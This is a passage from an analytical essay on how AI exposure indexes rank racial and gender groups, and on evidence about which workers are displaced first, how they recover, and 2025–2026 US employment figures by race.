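| Hispanic women | 32.5% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 32% |

Among both men and women, Asian workers are the most likely to hold management and professional jobs, followed by white, Black and Hispanic workers. The order is reversed for production, transport and construction jobs. Someone who expects driverless trucks and construction robots will therefore rank the groups' exposure to AI in the opposite order from someone who expects only better chatbots, even if both use the same employment figures.

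Counting only the tasks that AI takes over, and not those it helps with, can also produce a different ranking. A good reason to do so is that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that changes in employment were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. This method shifts measured exposure toward lower-paid jobs. In Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's data, the ten occupations that lean most toward augmentation pay an average of $55 an hour, while the ten that lean most toward automation pay $33.

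On its own, though, this probably narrows the racial gaps rather than reversing them. These jobs pay $33 an hour, only a little below the overall average of about $38, so they are not mainly the lowest-paid jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory gave automated use twice the weight of augmentation and still found white and Asian workers overrepresented among the most exposed.

A more serious problem with the usual ranking is that it doesn't show which exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs. Black and Hispanic workers are less likely to have desk jobs, but those who do are more likely to be in office support. Among Black men with desk jobs, 21% are in office support, compared with 12% of white men with desk jobs. Office support jobs have the weakest prospects of the exposed jobs. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* gives official projections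 for the most exposed occupations from 2024 to 2034. Employment is expected to grow by 7.2% in those that require a bachelor's degree and fall by 3.6% in those that require a high school diploma or less.

Of the 37.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs, Brookings identified 6.1 million whose savings, age, skills or local opportunities would make a job loss hard to get through. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work, and 86% are women. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, examined jobs chosen on a similar basis and reports that Black women's share of the most vulnerable ones is more than one and a half times their share of the workforce.

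That figure mostly reflects a gap between women and men. Women hold more than eight in ten of these jobs but slightly under half of all jobs, so they are overrepresented by a factor of about 1.7. For white women, Latinas and Native American women, the factor is nearly 2. Black women are therefore no more overrepresented than the average woman, and somewhat less so than white women. The measure is strong evidence that women in office work are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that Black workers are the most vulnerable.

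Forecasts of who will need to change occupation depend on assumptions about adoption and growth as well as exposure. McKinsey projects that Black and Latino workers will be about 20% more likely than white workers to have to change careers by 2035 (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*).

Workers' expectations also contradict the indexes. In a survey for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 12% of Black workers said AI would replace their job outright, compared with 4% of white workers. Low-paid workers were also more pessimistic than high-paid ones, although half of those without a degree who earned under $50,000 never used AI at work. The more pessimistic workers may be wrong about the technology, but they may also know things that no index records, such as how secure their jobs are or how their employer treated people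 in the last round of layoffs.

### How much depends on the cutoff

The size of the racial gap depends on which jobs count as exposed. By Kochhar's figures, Black workers were three-quarters as likely as white workers to hold the most exposed jobs. If we count all but the least exposed jobs, the shares are 82% of Asian, 81% of white, 73% of Black and 66% of Hispanic workers. The groups rank in the same order, but Black workers are nine-tenths as likely as white workers to be exposed, and the gap between white and Asian workers almost disappears.

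The cutoff matters most for tasks that AI could do only with software that nobody has built yet. Eloundou and colleagues gave such tasks half credit, but nothing in the data dictates that figure. Without any credit, the legal assistant's score falls from 0.55 to 0.35, and with full credit it rises to 0.75. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit and counted how many US workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5:

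| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

One arbitrary choice changes the number of exposed workers in the 2023 ratings by a factor of more than 13. Mouchel and colleagues produced new ratings with seven language models that anyone can download. They gave the models recent news, research and details about each workplace, and told them to base each rating on whatever takes up most of the task's time. The models counted fewer tasks that AI could do only with future software, so the same choice changes their totals less.

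The third column adjusts the new ratings to match Claude's usage records, which shifts exposure toward well-paid workers. Under the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth were in exposed occupations. After the adjustment, the shares were 0.5% and 38.4%. Since Black and Hispanic workers are overrepresented in low-paid jobs, an index tied to Claude usage will probably show them as less exposed, relative to white and Asian workers, than one based on theoretical ratings alone. Claude's records also omit people who use other AI products, such as a clerk who uses a different chatbot or software that the employer bought from another supplier. These are reasons for caution about the larger Asian gap that Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found.

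### How much depends on the rater

Language models give very different estimates of how much of a job they can do. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of British tasks and occupations. The share of jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were much more similar, with correlations between any two models of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

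*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates jobs by how well AI could learn them through trial and reward, found a similar result using three newer models and American occupations. The level of exposure depended on the model, but the broad relationship with other exposure measures held for all three.

When a model is used to rate jobs' exposure to AI, its version matters as well as its maker. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports that switching to an earlier version of the same model had a larger effect on which roles looked most exposed than switching to a competitor's current model. A researcher who tests only the latest models from several companies may therefore underestimate how much the results depend on the choice of model.

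The instructions and evidence given to the models can greatly change an individual occupation's score. In Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index, court reporters fell from 0.96 on the 2023 ratings to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Just giving the models background information and asking them to break tasks into parts moved 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, from above the 0.5 cutoff to below it, and none in the other direction.

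Such disagreements seem unlikely to reverse the order of white and Black workers, as long as physical work scores near zero. Suppose an index gave one score to management and professional jobs, another to office support, and zero to everything else. With the 2025 job shares, Black men would rank as more exposed than white men only if office support scored about five times as high as management and professional jobs. For Black women to rank above white women, it would have to score more than 20 times as high. No plausible disagreement about language models is that large.

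The ranking of white and Asian women relative to each other is much less certain. It would reverse if office support scored about twice as high as professional work. A rater could produce that result by rating AI as poor at engineering or medicine but able to do most clerical work.

Averaging several raters reduces random disagreement. Henseke and colleagues estimate that it raises the reliability of their index from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the models make. If they all underestimate how much of a warehouse worker's or home health aide's job involves paperwork, for instance, they will all understate the exposure of Black workers.

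### What a score leaves out

Most American indexes use O\*NET, which describes occupations rather than individual workers, so they miss differences between workers in the same occupation. Henseke and colleagues captured some of these differences using a survey that asked British workers how important each task is in their own job.

Equally exposed groups can have very different job outcomes. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. In occupations at the high end of Pew's exposure scale, employment grew by an estimated 17.8% for men and 0.5% for women. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of this gap. AI may not be the cause, since the comparison starts years before ChatGPT, but a forecast based on exposure scores would have missed the difference.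 Such forecasts could also miss differences between racial groups.

Employers also decide whether to use AI for the tasks it can do. The task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies received the top score in the 2023 ratings, yet Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Laws, the need for human checks or incompatible software may prevent such uses. These obstacles could affect racial groups differently. Black workers are more likely than white workers to have government jobs, so if public agencies adopt AI more slowly than private firms, an index would overstate the near-term risk to Black workers.

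Demand can outweigh exposure too. The US government now officially classifies occupations by their exposure to AI, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to the technology site TechInformed, the bureau combined three theoretical indexes with usage records from Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and put 206 occupations in the highest of four categories. Customer service agents and web developers are both in that category, but the bureau projects that customer service will lose 141,800 jobs (5%) by 2035, while web development will grow by nearly 4%. The categories don't distinguish between automation and augmentation, and the bureau warns against reading them as job forecasts.

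Observed exposure matches the bureau's projections slightly better than theoretical exposure does. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected job growth falls by 0.6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in coverage, but has no correlation with the 2023 ratings alone. This is weak support for the observed measure, since the projections are only expert judgments. Earlier indexes also have a discouraging record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known attempt to measure which jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those were still growing healthily a decade later.

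Finally, AI has improved since many of the ratings were made. Eloundou and colleagues' raters had to imagine a language model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing of recent events, and researchers were still using their scores in 2026. Usage records don't fully correct for this, because Massenkoff and McCrory leave a task out of a job's observed exposure if raters judged it infeasible in 2023, even if Claude now does it every day. So far this excludes only about 3% of Claude's use, but the share could grow as AI takes on work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

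## Who is laid off first, and who recovers?

An exposure index gives all bookkeepers the same score, but bookkeepers of different races may face different risks of losing their jobs and fare differently afterwards. Economists and sociologists have measured both differences between Black and white workers since the 1980s. Black workers have lost their jobs more often in almost every period, even within the same broad kinds of work. They also take longer to find a new job, but recent studies find that displaced Black and white workers lose similar percentages of their earnings in the long run.

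### The risk of displacement

The longest record is the government's survey of displaced workers. *Unequally Insecure* (Wrigley-Field and Seltzer, 2019) uses its rounds from 1984 to 2018 to compare the shares of non-Hispanic Black and white workers who were displaced at least once in the previous three years. Depending on the survey, the share was 5–12% for white men and 6–17% for Black men. It was 4–9% for white women and 4–11% for Black women.

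The table shows how much higher the Black share was than the white share in the median survey of each decade.

| Surveys | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 19% | 27% |
| 1990s | 18% | 17% |
| 2000s | 24% | 26% |
| 2010s | 27% | 34% |

According to the paper's abstract, the excess has doubled for women and tripled for men since the 1990s, but on these medians it grew by half for women and doubled for men. The growth also depends on the starting point, because Black men's excess risk was unusually low in the 1990s. Since the 1980s, it has risen only from 27% to 34%. The 1980s figure seems sound, since a 1998 study by Robert Fairlie and Lori Kletzer, summarized by Wrigley-Field and Seltzer, found an excess of 30% for men using the surveys of 1984 to 1992. That study built on a 1991 study by Kletzer, which also found that Black workers lost jobs more often than white workers.

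The racial gap in job loss was widest just before the Great Recession of 2007–09, at 54% for men in the 2008 survey and 37% for women in the 2006 survey. In the 2018 survey, Black women in every age group were less likely than white women to have lost a job.

A college degree protects Black workers from job loss less than one might expect. In the 1980s, Black graduates had a lower risk of displacement than white workers without a degree. By the early 2000s, the two groups faced about the same risk. In the 2018 survey, 6.2% of Black men with a degree had lost a job, compared with 5.1% of white men without one. In the Great Recession, a fifth of Black men without a degree lost a job within three years.

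Young workers have the highest risk of job loss and the largest racial gaps. In every survey, Black men in their twenties lost jobs at a higher rate than white men of the same age, by between 12% and 61%. Before 2000, Black women in their sixties typically lost jobs 55% as often as white women of the same age, and the rates for Black and white men in their sixties were about equal. By the mid-2000s, Black men of every age were more likely than white men to lose their jobs.

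### Higher risk in the same kinds of jobs

Black workers might lose jobs more often simply because they hold less secure ones. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer tested this by splitting the gap in displacement rates into two parts:

gap = Σ *s̄*(*o*) × [*p*(B,*o*) − *p*(W,*o*)] + Σ [*s*(B,*o*) − *s*(W,*o*)] × *p̄*(*o*)

As before, *s* is the share of a group working in occupation *o*, and *p* is that group's chance of displacement there. B and W stand for Black and white workers, and a bar marks the average of their two figures. The first sum is the part of the gap due to unequal risks within occupations, and the second is the part due to the two groups being distributed differently across occupations.

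Take an invented economy with two kinds of jobs:

| | Black share | White share | Black risk | White risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer jobs | 50% | 60% | 5% | 4% |
| Riskier jobs | 50% | 40% | 10% | 8% |

Overall, 7.5% of Black workers and 5.6% of white workers lose their jobs, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Unequal risks for Black and white workers in the same kind of job account for 1.45 points of the gap (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2). The other 0.45 points come from the uneven distribution of Black and white workers across the two kinds of jobs.

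In the actual figures, sorting between six broad occupational groups explained most of the gap among women in the 1980s but has mattered much less since. Among men, neither sorting nor unequal risks within occupations consistently explained more of the gap until the 2004 survey. After that, unequal risks within occupations accounted for most of it in every survey, and in the 2010 survey they added almost 4 percentage points to Black men's displacement rate. This fits Enriquez and Kurtulus's finding that occupation explained two-thirds of Black machine operators' relative losses to Japanese imports, since those losses occurred in the earlier period.

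The racial gap in job loss changed the most among managers and professionals. In the 1990s, white managers and professionals were about as likely as Black ones to lose their jobs, or more so. From the 2004 survey onward, the Black rate was higher. Differences in industry don't explain the gap, because Black workers are somewhat less likely than white workers to be in the industries with the most displacement. During the Great Recession, white men's concentration in manufacturing and construction narrowed the gap among men by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

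Wrigley-Field and Seltzer also scored detailed occupations by how routine the work was, as a rough guide to how easily machines could replace workers. Differences in routine work, pay, years in the job and how easily the job could be moved abroad explained little of the racial gap.

Government work once offset part of Black workers' higher risk of job loss, because they were more likely than white workers to be public employees. Over a three-year period, 1–3% of public employees typically lost their jobs, compared with 5–12% of private employees. In the 1980s and early 1990s, government work narrowed the gap in job loss between Black and white workers by about half a percentage point. But the share of Black women who worked in government fell from 27% in 1984 to 21% in 2018, while the share of white women stayed near 18%. In the mid-2000s, Black managers and professionals in government also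 began to lose their jobs more often than their white colleagues.

These comparisons can't prove that employers treated Black and white workers differently in the same job. Each survey reached only 111 to 336 displaced Black women and 124 to 424 displaced Black men, too few to compare hundreds of occupations. Some of the unexplained gap may arise because Black and white workers hold different jobs that these comparisons group together. Black managers, for instance, may tend to run the stores that a chain closes first. Some of the gap is probably discrimination. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer cite a study of cases that the Ohio Civil Rights Commission verified, in which private employers used cost-cutting as a pretext for discriminatory firings.

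Whatever its cause, this gap affects how AI exposure indexes should be read. By Kochhar's figures, Black workers were three-quarters as likely as white workers to hold the jobs most exposed to AI. If Black men in those jobs had a displacement rate 34% above white men's, as they did across all jobs in the 2010s, their higher displacement rate would offset their lower exposure (0.75 × 1.34 ≈ 1). For women, with a gap of 27%, it would nearly do so. Layoffs caused by AI may not follow the general pattern, but comparing groups by exposure alone assumes no racial gap in displacement rates, which has rarely been true.

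### First fired, but not last hired

A common explanation for high Black unemployment is that employers hire Black workers last in a boom and fire them first in a recession. Most of the early evidence came from unemployment rates, which rise whether people lose jobs more often or take longer to find them. *Last Hired, First Fired?* (Couch and Fairlie, 2010) separated these two causes by following individual men aged 25 to 55 from month to month between 1989 and 2004.

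In an average month, 2.2% of employed Black men and 1.1% of employed white men became unemployed. Of those already unemployed, 29.4% of Black men and 33.6% of white men found a job by the following month. If these rates stayed constant, the unemployment rate would settle at

*u* = *e* / (*e* + *x*)

where *e* is the rate of entering unemployment and *x* is the rate of leaving it for work. This gives 2.2 / (2.2 + 29.4), or 7.0%, for Black men and 3.2% for white men. If Black men became unemployed only as often as white men but still found work more slowly, their rate would be 3.6%. The difference in job loss therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap. (Couch and Fairlie write "as much as 95%", which doesn't match their own figures.) Giving white men the Black rate of job loss instead closes a little under four-fifths of the gap.

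Rising unemployment also increased Black men's risk of job loss more than white men's. Each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state raised the monthly risk by 0.16 percentage points for white men and 0.27 for Black men. Black men's monthly risk was roughly 0.8 points higher than that of comparable white men when the unemployment rate was about 4%, and 1.2 points higher when it was about 8%.

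This supports "first fired" only in a limited sense. A four-point rise in unemployment would add about 0.66 points to white men's risk, or 60% of their average risk, and about 1.09 points to Black men's, or 50% of their average. Black men's risk rises by more percentage points because it starts higher, but not by a larger proportion. The displaced-worker surveys give stronger support, because the ratio of Black to white men's displacement rates jumped in the surveys covering the two major recessions.

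The evidence for "last hired" is weaker. Unemployed Black men were less likely than unemployed white men to find work, but the difference was about the same whether the economy was strong or weak. When Couch and Fairlie included men who were neither working nor looking for work, they found that employers hired unemployed Black men early in a recovery and Black men from outside the labor force later. The unemployment gap narrows in a boom mainly because fewer Black men lose their jobs.

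Age, schooling, occupation and industry explain very little of this. If Black men had moved in and out of work at the same rates as white men with the same characteristics, the unemployment gap would have been 0.4 percentage points instead of 4.0. The unexplained part was larger around recessions (4.4 points) than before them (3.3 points). Couch and Fairlie note that discrimination costs an employer less when there are plenty of other applicants, which could produce this pattern. Differences in seniority or school quality, which their data did not include, could also produce it.

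### Layoffs inside one company

Company records can answer some questions that household surveys leave open. *Who's Displaced First?* (Elvira and Zatzick, 2002) studied 8,918 full-time employees of an American financial company that was cutting costs between 1990 and 1993. The company had no union, two-fifths of its staff were clerical, and automation caused some of the job losses, so it is a closer match than a car plant for the offices that AI may affect.

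The company laid off 15% of its Black employees, 12% of its Hispanic employees and 8% each of its white and Asian employees. Elvira and Zatzick then compared people in similar positions, accounting for business unit, occupation, rank, pay, years with the company and performance ratings. About 79% of the gap between Black and white employees, or 5 percentage points, and 59% of the gap between Hispanic and white employees remained.

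They also looked for individual layoffs that were hard to justify. For each person laid off, they searched for a colleague of another race in the same unit, occupation and rank who had a worse rating or less seniority. In nine of the company's ten units, laid-off Black employees were more likely than laid-off white employees to have such a colleague.

Black employees had slightly lower average ratings than white employees (3.58 out of 5, against 3.78). If supervisors rated Black employees unfairly, adjusting for ratings would hide some of the discrimination. On the other hand, Black employees' work may have differed in ways the ratings missed. The data show that large racial gaps can arise within similar office jobs, but they cover only one company in one region during a severe downturn, so they can't establish how common such gaps are.

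The company's human resources department monitored promotions, raises and ratings more closely than layoffs. Racial gaps in those decisions were smaller than in layoffs, and were clear only for Black employees. Elvira and Zatzick think the monitoring helped, although promotion decisions also differ from layoff decisions in other ways.

Seniority can't explain the company's layoffs. Black employees had worked there an average of 9.9 years and white employees 9.7, and managers gave seniority little weight, partly because technology was replacing some of the jobs. Seniority matters a great deal in other workplaces. The sociologist Alexandra Kalev told CNN (2019) that many executives cut staff by the rule of "last in, first out" without realizing how this affects diversity. If a company has only recently begun to hire Black workers, they are the first to lose their jobs under that rule, even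 if nobody intends it.

But a seniority rule also limits favoritism, so a long-serving Black employee may be safer under a strict rule than under a manager who can choose whom to lay off. An earlier study of a unionized company, which Elvira and Zatzick cite, found little evidence that race directly affected who left, though many of those who left had accepted an offer to go. If employers using AI prefer to keep people with newer skills, as Elvira and Zatzick suggest happens in restructuring generally, long service will protect everyone less.

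### Finding work again

Among long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, 66.9% of white, 64.2% of Hispanic and 60.9% of Black workers had a job in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate for Asian workers was 85.3%, but it was 63.5% in the survey two years earlier. The average of the two, about 74%, is probably a better guide than either figure alone.

The six-point gap in reemployment between Black and white workers is also uncertain. If the survey reached 200 long-tenured displaced Black workers, a plausible number given past rounds, chance alone could move their reemployment rate by about 7 points in either direction. The survey also measures reemployment at a single point in time, so a person who lost a job in early 2023 had nearly three years to find another, while a person who lost one in December 2025 had only weeks. A group that lost its jobs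 later in the period would therefore have a lower rate even if its members found work just as quickly.

Older evidence makes a real gap likely. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer cite Henry Farber's estimate that nonwhite workers displaced between 1981 and 2013 were about 10 percentage points less likely than white workers to have a new job when surveyed, after adjusting for sex, age, education and time in the lost job. Fairlie and Kletzer found that Black men displaced in the 1980s spent longer unemployed than white men. The disadvantage in finding work therefore dates back at least to the factory closures and continued after them.

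So far, displaced office workers have not had more trouble finding work than others. In January 2026, 69.2% of people displaced from sales and office jobs had found work, compared with 65% to 67% in the other major occupational groups. Former government employees did worse, at 57.8%. Black workers are overrepresented in government, so public job cuts may explain part of their lower reemployment rate. The share of reemployed full-time workers who earned at least as much as before fell from about 62% in the previous survey to about 49%.

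### Similar percentage losses

If Black workers find jobs more slowly, we would expect them to lose a larger share of their earnings. Quinby and Wettstein tested this in *Is the Scarring from Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* (2025) with Social Security records covering 1% of the population. "Scarring" is the lasting damage that unemployment does to a person's earnings.

They studied men aged 28 to 45 who had worked for one employer throughout the five years before the recession of 1990–91, 2000–01 or 2008–09. The records don't give the reason a man left his job. Quinby and Wettstein therefore counted him as displaced if he left during the recession and his earnings fell more than those of three-quarters of the men who left. They compared him with men of the same race who had kept their jobs, and then compared the results for the two races:

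extra Black loss = (displaced Black − retained Black) − (displaced white − retained white)

Each term is the change in the logarithm of earnings since before the recession, so the formula compares proportional losses rather than dollars.

The ranges below cover the three recessions. The figures for Black workers come from *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* (2025), Quinby and Wettstein's shorter account of the study.

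| Earnings relative to men of the same race who kept their jobs | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| One year later | 79–88% lower | 80–90% lower |
| Ten years later | 28–40% lower | 32–47% lower |

White men's earnings had already dropped by 55–66% in the year they left their jobs. The drop was this large partly because a man had to lose a lot of pay to count as displaced, but that definition does not explain the further fall a year later. After the recession of 1990–91, Black men's loss was still 23 percentage points larger than white men's in 1999, but after the next two recessions, any extra loss for Black men had disappeared within ten years.

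Quinby and Wettstein conclude that Black men did not lose disproportionately in the long run, but their estimates are imprecise because only about 225 to 310 of the displaced men in each recession were Black. The estimates are compatible with no racial difference in any of the recessions, but also with a fairly large one.

*Job Displacement in the United States by Race, Education, and Parental Income* (Shiro and Butcher 2022), a Brookings report, reached a similar result with different data, from a survey that has followed American families since 1968. The report covers men and women aged 25 to 55 who lost a job between 1989 and 2019 after at least two years of full-time work for the same employer. Each year 2.5% of Black workers and 1.5% of white workers lost a job, so the Black rate was 67% higher. Displaced workers' earnings fell by 57% in the first year and were still 25% lower in the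 tenth, with a nearly identical pattern for both races.

That 67% excess is about twice what the displaced-worker surveys showed for the 2010s. Shiro and Butcher's data group people who were fired with people laid off for lack of work, and Black workers may have been fired more often. Shiro and Butcher also counted every displacement, whereas Wrigley-Field and Seltzer counted each person once per survey, no matter how many jobs they had lost.

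Displaced workers' hours recovered within five years, but their hourly wages stayed 9–18% lower. Graduates seem to have recovered least. Ten years after displacement, they earned 36% less than graduates who had kept their jobs, compared with a loss of 18% for workers without a degree. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that AI could cause unusually lasting losses if it displaces professionals.

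These results are also less secure than the close match between the races suggests. Quinby and Wettstein tried to repeat their own analysis with the same family survey but gave up because it included too few displaced Black workers and too many participants had dropped out.

### What equal losses may hide

Both studies leave out workers without a stable job, which could make the racial gap in recovery look smaller than it is. If employers lay off Black workers more readily than equally good white workers, the Black men who keep a job for five years will tend to be better at it than the white men who do. Their skills should help them recover faster after losing that job, so if they recover only as well as the white men, something else is slowing their recovery. Quinby and Wettstein therefore warn that their findings may understate the racial gap in scarring.

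The same reasoning applies to who gets laid off from those stable jobs. If a displaced Black man is on average 10% more productive than a displaced white man, but employers offer Black applicants 10% less than their work is worth, their new jobs will pay about the same. Equal losses would then reflect discrimination in both layoffs and pay offers rather than fair treatment.

Plant closings offer a way to check, because the employer dismisses everyone. A working paper, *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender*, found that closings hurt the earnings of minority workers substantially more than those of white workers, but selective layoffs seemed to hurt white men most. A new employer may take a layoff as a sign that a white man was a weaker worker, but read less into it when the worker is Black. That fits the idea that unequal firing hides unequal hiring. The evidence is only suggestive, since the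 paper changed substantially before its publication in 2011, and Shiro and Butcher had too few closings in their data to make the same comparison by race. If the idea is right, an employer that uses AI to shut a whole call center could cause a wider racial gap in earnings losses than one that dismisses only a few workers.

The five-year rule also excludes most displaced people, since more than half of the workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had held their jobs for less than three years. The racial gap in the risk of displacement is largest among young workers and recent hires, who are left out of a study of established men. Quinby and Wettstein cite another study that found similar losses by race among low-wage workers, though again with wide margins of error. They focused on men because white women in the earlier recessions were much less attached to the labor force than Black women.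 Neither study covers Hispanic or Asian workers separately.

Finally, the study compares displaced workers with workers of the same race who kept their jobs, and the Black men in that comparison group also fell behind. Within about five years of each recession, their earnings had fallen 6–7% relative to those of white men who had kept their jobs. Some of them lost their jobs later, which lowers the baseline for displaced Black men. Comparing Black men with each other rather than with white men may also be why the study shows no Black disadvantage in returning to work, while the government's surveys do.

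### Equal percentages, unequal hardship

A similar percentage loss costs a white worker more dollars but leaves a Black worker with less to live on. In Quinby and Wettstein's study, displaced white men had earned an average of $35,030 before the recession of 2008–09, and displaced Black men $29,750. A lasting loss of 35% would cost a white man with average earnings about $12,300 a year, leaving him about $22,800. It would cost a Black man with average earnings about $10,400, leaving him about $19,300.

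When households lose income, those with less savings must cut their spending more. If two households each lose $2,000 a month for six months, one with $12,000 in the bank can go on spending as before, while one with $3,000 must cut its spending by $1,500 a month. Quinby and Wettstein note that displaced Black workers have smaller reserves to live on while they search for work, so the same loss of pay will tend to force them to cut spending more. The adaptive capacity index includes savings for this reason, and unemployment insurance matters most to people with no savings.

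People without savings may also have to accept a worse job, so a high reemployment rate can be a sign of need as well as success. After the recession of 1990–91, displaced Black men returned to work slightly faster than displaced white men, relative to men of their own race who had kept their jobs. Yet this was also the recession in which Black men's earnings losses were clearly larger. Quinby and Wettstein suggest that these men may have settled for lower pay because they couldn't afford to wait or because they expected employers to discriminate against them.

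Repeated job losses add to the damage. At Shiro and Butcher's yearly rates, 40% of Black workers and 26% of white workers would lose a job at least once in twenty years, assuming each year's risk is independent. About 8.8% of Black workers and 3.6% of white workers would lose one at least twice. The true figures for repeated losses are probably higher, because displaced workers start their next jobs as new hires, who face the greatest risk. Even if each displacement cost both groups the same percentage of earnings, Black workers as a group would lose a 67% larger share of their earnings because they are displaced more often.

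The timing of a job loss also matters. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* cites research by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, who found that men displaced when unemployment was above 8% lost twice as much as men displaced when it was below 6%. If Black men's relative risk jumps in major recessions, as the displaced-worker surveys suggest, more of their job losses will come when displaced workers lose the most. Quinby and Wettstein compare men within the same recession, so their method can't detect this effect.

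Evidence is mixed on whether unemployment does more harm to the health of Black or white workers. Quinby and Wettstein cite research that found worse psychological effects among Black job seekers. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer cite a study in which stroke deaths associated with unemployment rose after the Great Recession among white men but not among Black men. They also cite research suggesting that job loss does more psychological harm where it is rare and more financial harm where it is common. If so, white professionals who lose secure careers to AI could suffer serious psychological harm that earnings figures don't capture.

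## Is AI already changing who has work?

There is little sign so far that AI has changed the racial pattern of unemployment in the United States. The Black unemployment rate was 6.4% in November 2026 and the white rate 3.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, the rates were 6.4% and 3.1%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment rate by race and ethnicity, January 2020–September 2026*. AI may already be making it harder for young people to get office jobs, but the main studies on this question compare workers by age and occupation, not by race.

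### The latest figures

The table adds the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October report. The white, Black and Asian categories include Hispanic people.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, November 2025 | 8.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Unemployment, October 2026 | 6.6% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Unemployment, November 2026 | 6.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
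| Share with a job, October 2026 | 57.9% | 58.9% | 64.8% | 63.7% |

Black unemployment fell by 1.8 percentage points in a year, but the share of Black adults with a job did not recover. It averaged 59.2% in 2024 and 58.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and was slightly lower in October 2026. Unemployment must therefore have fallen partly because people stopped looking for work. The share of white adults with a job also fell, from 60.0% in 2024 to 59.6% in 2025 and 58.9% in October 2026. The gap widened from 0.8 points in 2024 to 1.4 in 2025, then narrowed to about 1.0 in October 2026. These gaps look small partly because the white population is older and more of it has retired.

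Black women aged 20 and over are more likely than white women to have a job (57.3% against 54.9% in October 2026), but also about twice as likely to be unemployed (6.5% against 3.1%). Demos' *Black Women Are Being Left Behind in a Changing Labor Market* describes this unemployment gap as persistent.

Monthly changes in the Black unemployment rate are easy to overinterpret. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' test, a change in the Black rate has to be about 1 point to be statistically significant, compared with only about 0.3 for the white rate. Marketplace's *The labor market might be OK, but there are signs of stress* (2026) highlighted a full-point jump in Black unemployment in September 2026, which is right at that threshold. According to the Joint Center's *Workforce Policy*, unemployment among young Black workers fell from 20.8% to 14.4% between November and December 2025. Most of that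 drop was probably chance. The 1.8-point fall over the past year is too large to dismiss as chance, but it starts from an unusually bad month.

### Black women's losses in 2025

Employment fell most among Black women in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Black women suffered large employment losses in 2025* reports that the share with a job fell from 57.1% to 55.7%, one of the sharpest one-year falls in 25 years. The share fell by no more than half a percentage point among white women and Black men, and rose slightly among Hispanic and Asian women. Black women whose highest degree was a bachelor's had the steepest fall, at 3.5 points, compared with 0.3 points for those with advanced degrees.

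The institute blames the Trump administration's layoffs and buyouts of federal workers. The number of Black women in federal jobs fell by about 95,000, and the number in the public sector as a whole fell by 156,000. Black women gained 76,000 private-sector jobs, so the public sector accounts for the whole net loss of 79,000 jobs.

Public-sector job losses explain only part of the fall in Black women's employment rate. There are about 19 million Black women aged 16 and over, so a fall of 1.4 points is equivalent to about 270,000 jobs. Federal losses equal about a third of that number, and public-sector losses as a whole equal a little under three-fifths. The rest of the fall occurred because private employment of Black women grew more slowly than their population. The decline also began before the federal cuts, as the share of Black women with a job had already fallen by 0.7 points in 2024.

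Another difficulty is that Black men lost only about 6,000 federal jobs. Perhaps the cuts fell on agencies or occupations where Black women disproportionately worked, but estimates for such small groups are imprecise. The institute says it can't explain why the losses seem so concentrated among Black women.

Tariffs may have reduced employment in industries that depend on imported materials. Black women lost about 52,000 manufacturing jobs in 2025, and Black men lost 23,000. But Black workers are less likely than white workers to have factory jobs, so a general loss of factory work would not by itself widen the racial gap. Black men also gained 95,000 jobs in wholesale and retail trade, although higher import prices should have hurt those industries.

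The effect of the retreat from diversity programs is harder to judge. The institute suggests that Black women may have been casualties of an "anti-equity backlash" but doesn't test this. If employers had become less willing to hire Black people in general, Black men should have lost private-sector jobs too, but they gained 179,000, including 108,000 in professional and business services. A backlash could still have hurt Black women more, for instance if they held more of the jobs the programs created or opened up.

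AI could explain some of the private-sector losses. Black women lost 42,000 jobs in finance and 30,000 in professional and business services, two industries that employ many office workers. Black men gained jobs in professional and business services, but this doesn't rule AI out, because men and women tend to do different jobs there. But if exposure to AI had been the main cause of the losses in 2025, Asian women should have been among the first to lose work. Instead, their employment rate rose. The gap between Black and white unemployment also narrowed from 4.3 percentage points in November 2025 to 2.9 a year later, while AI was still improving quickly.

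### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

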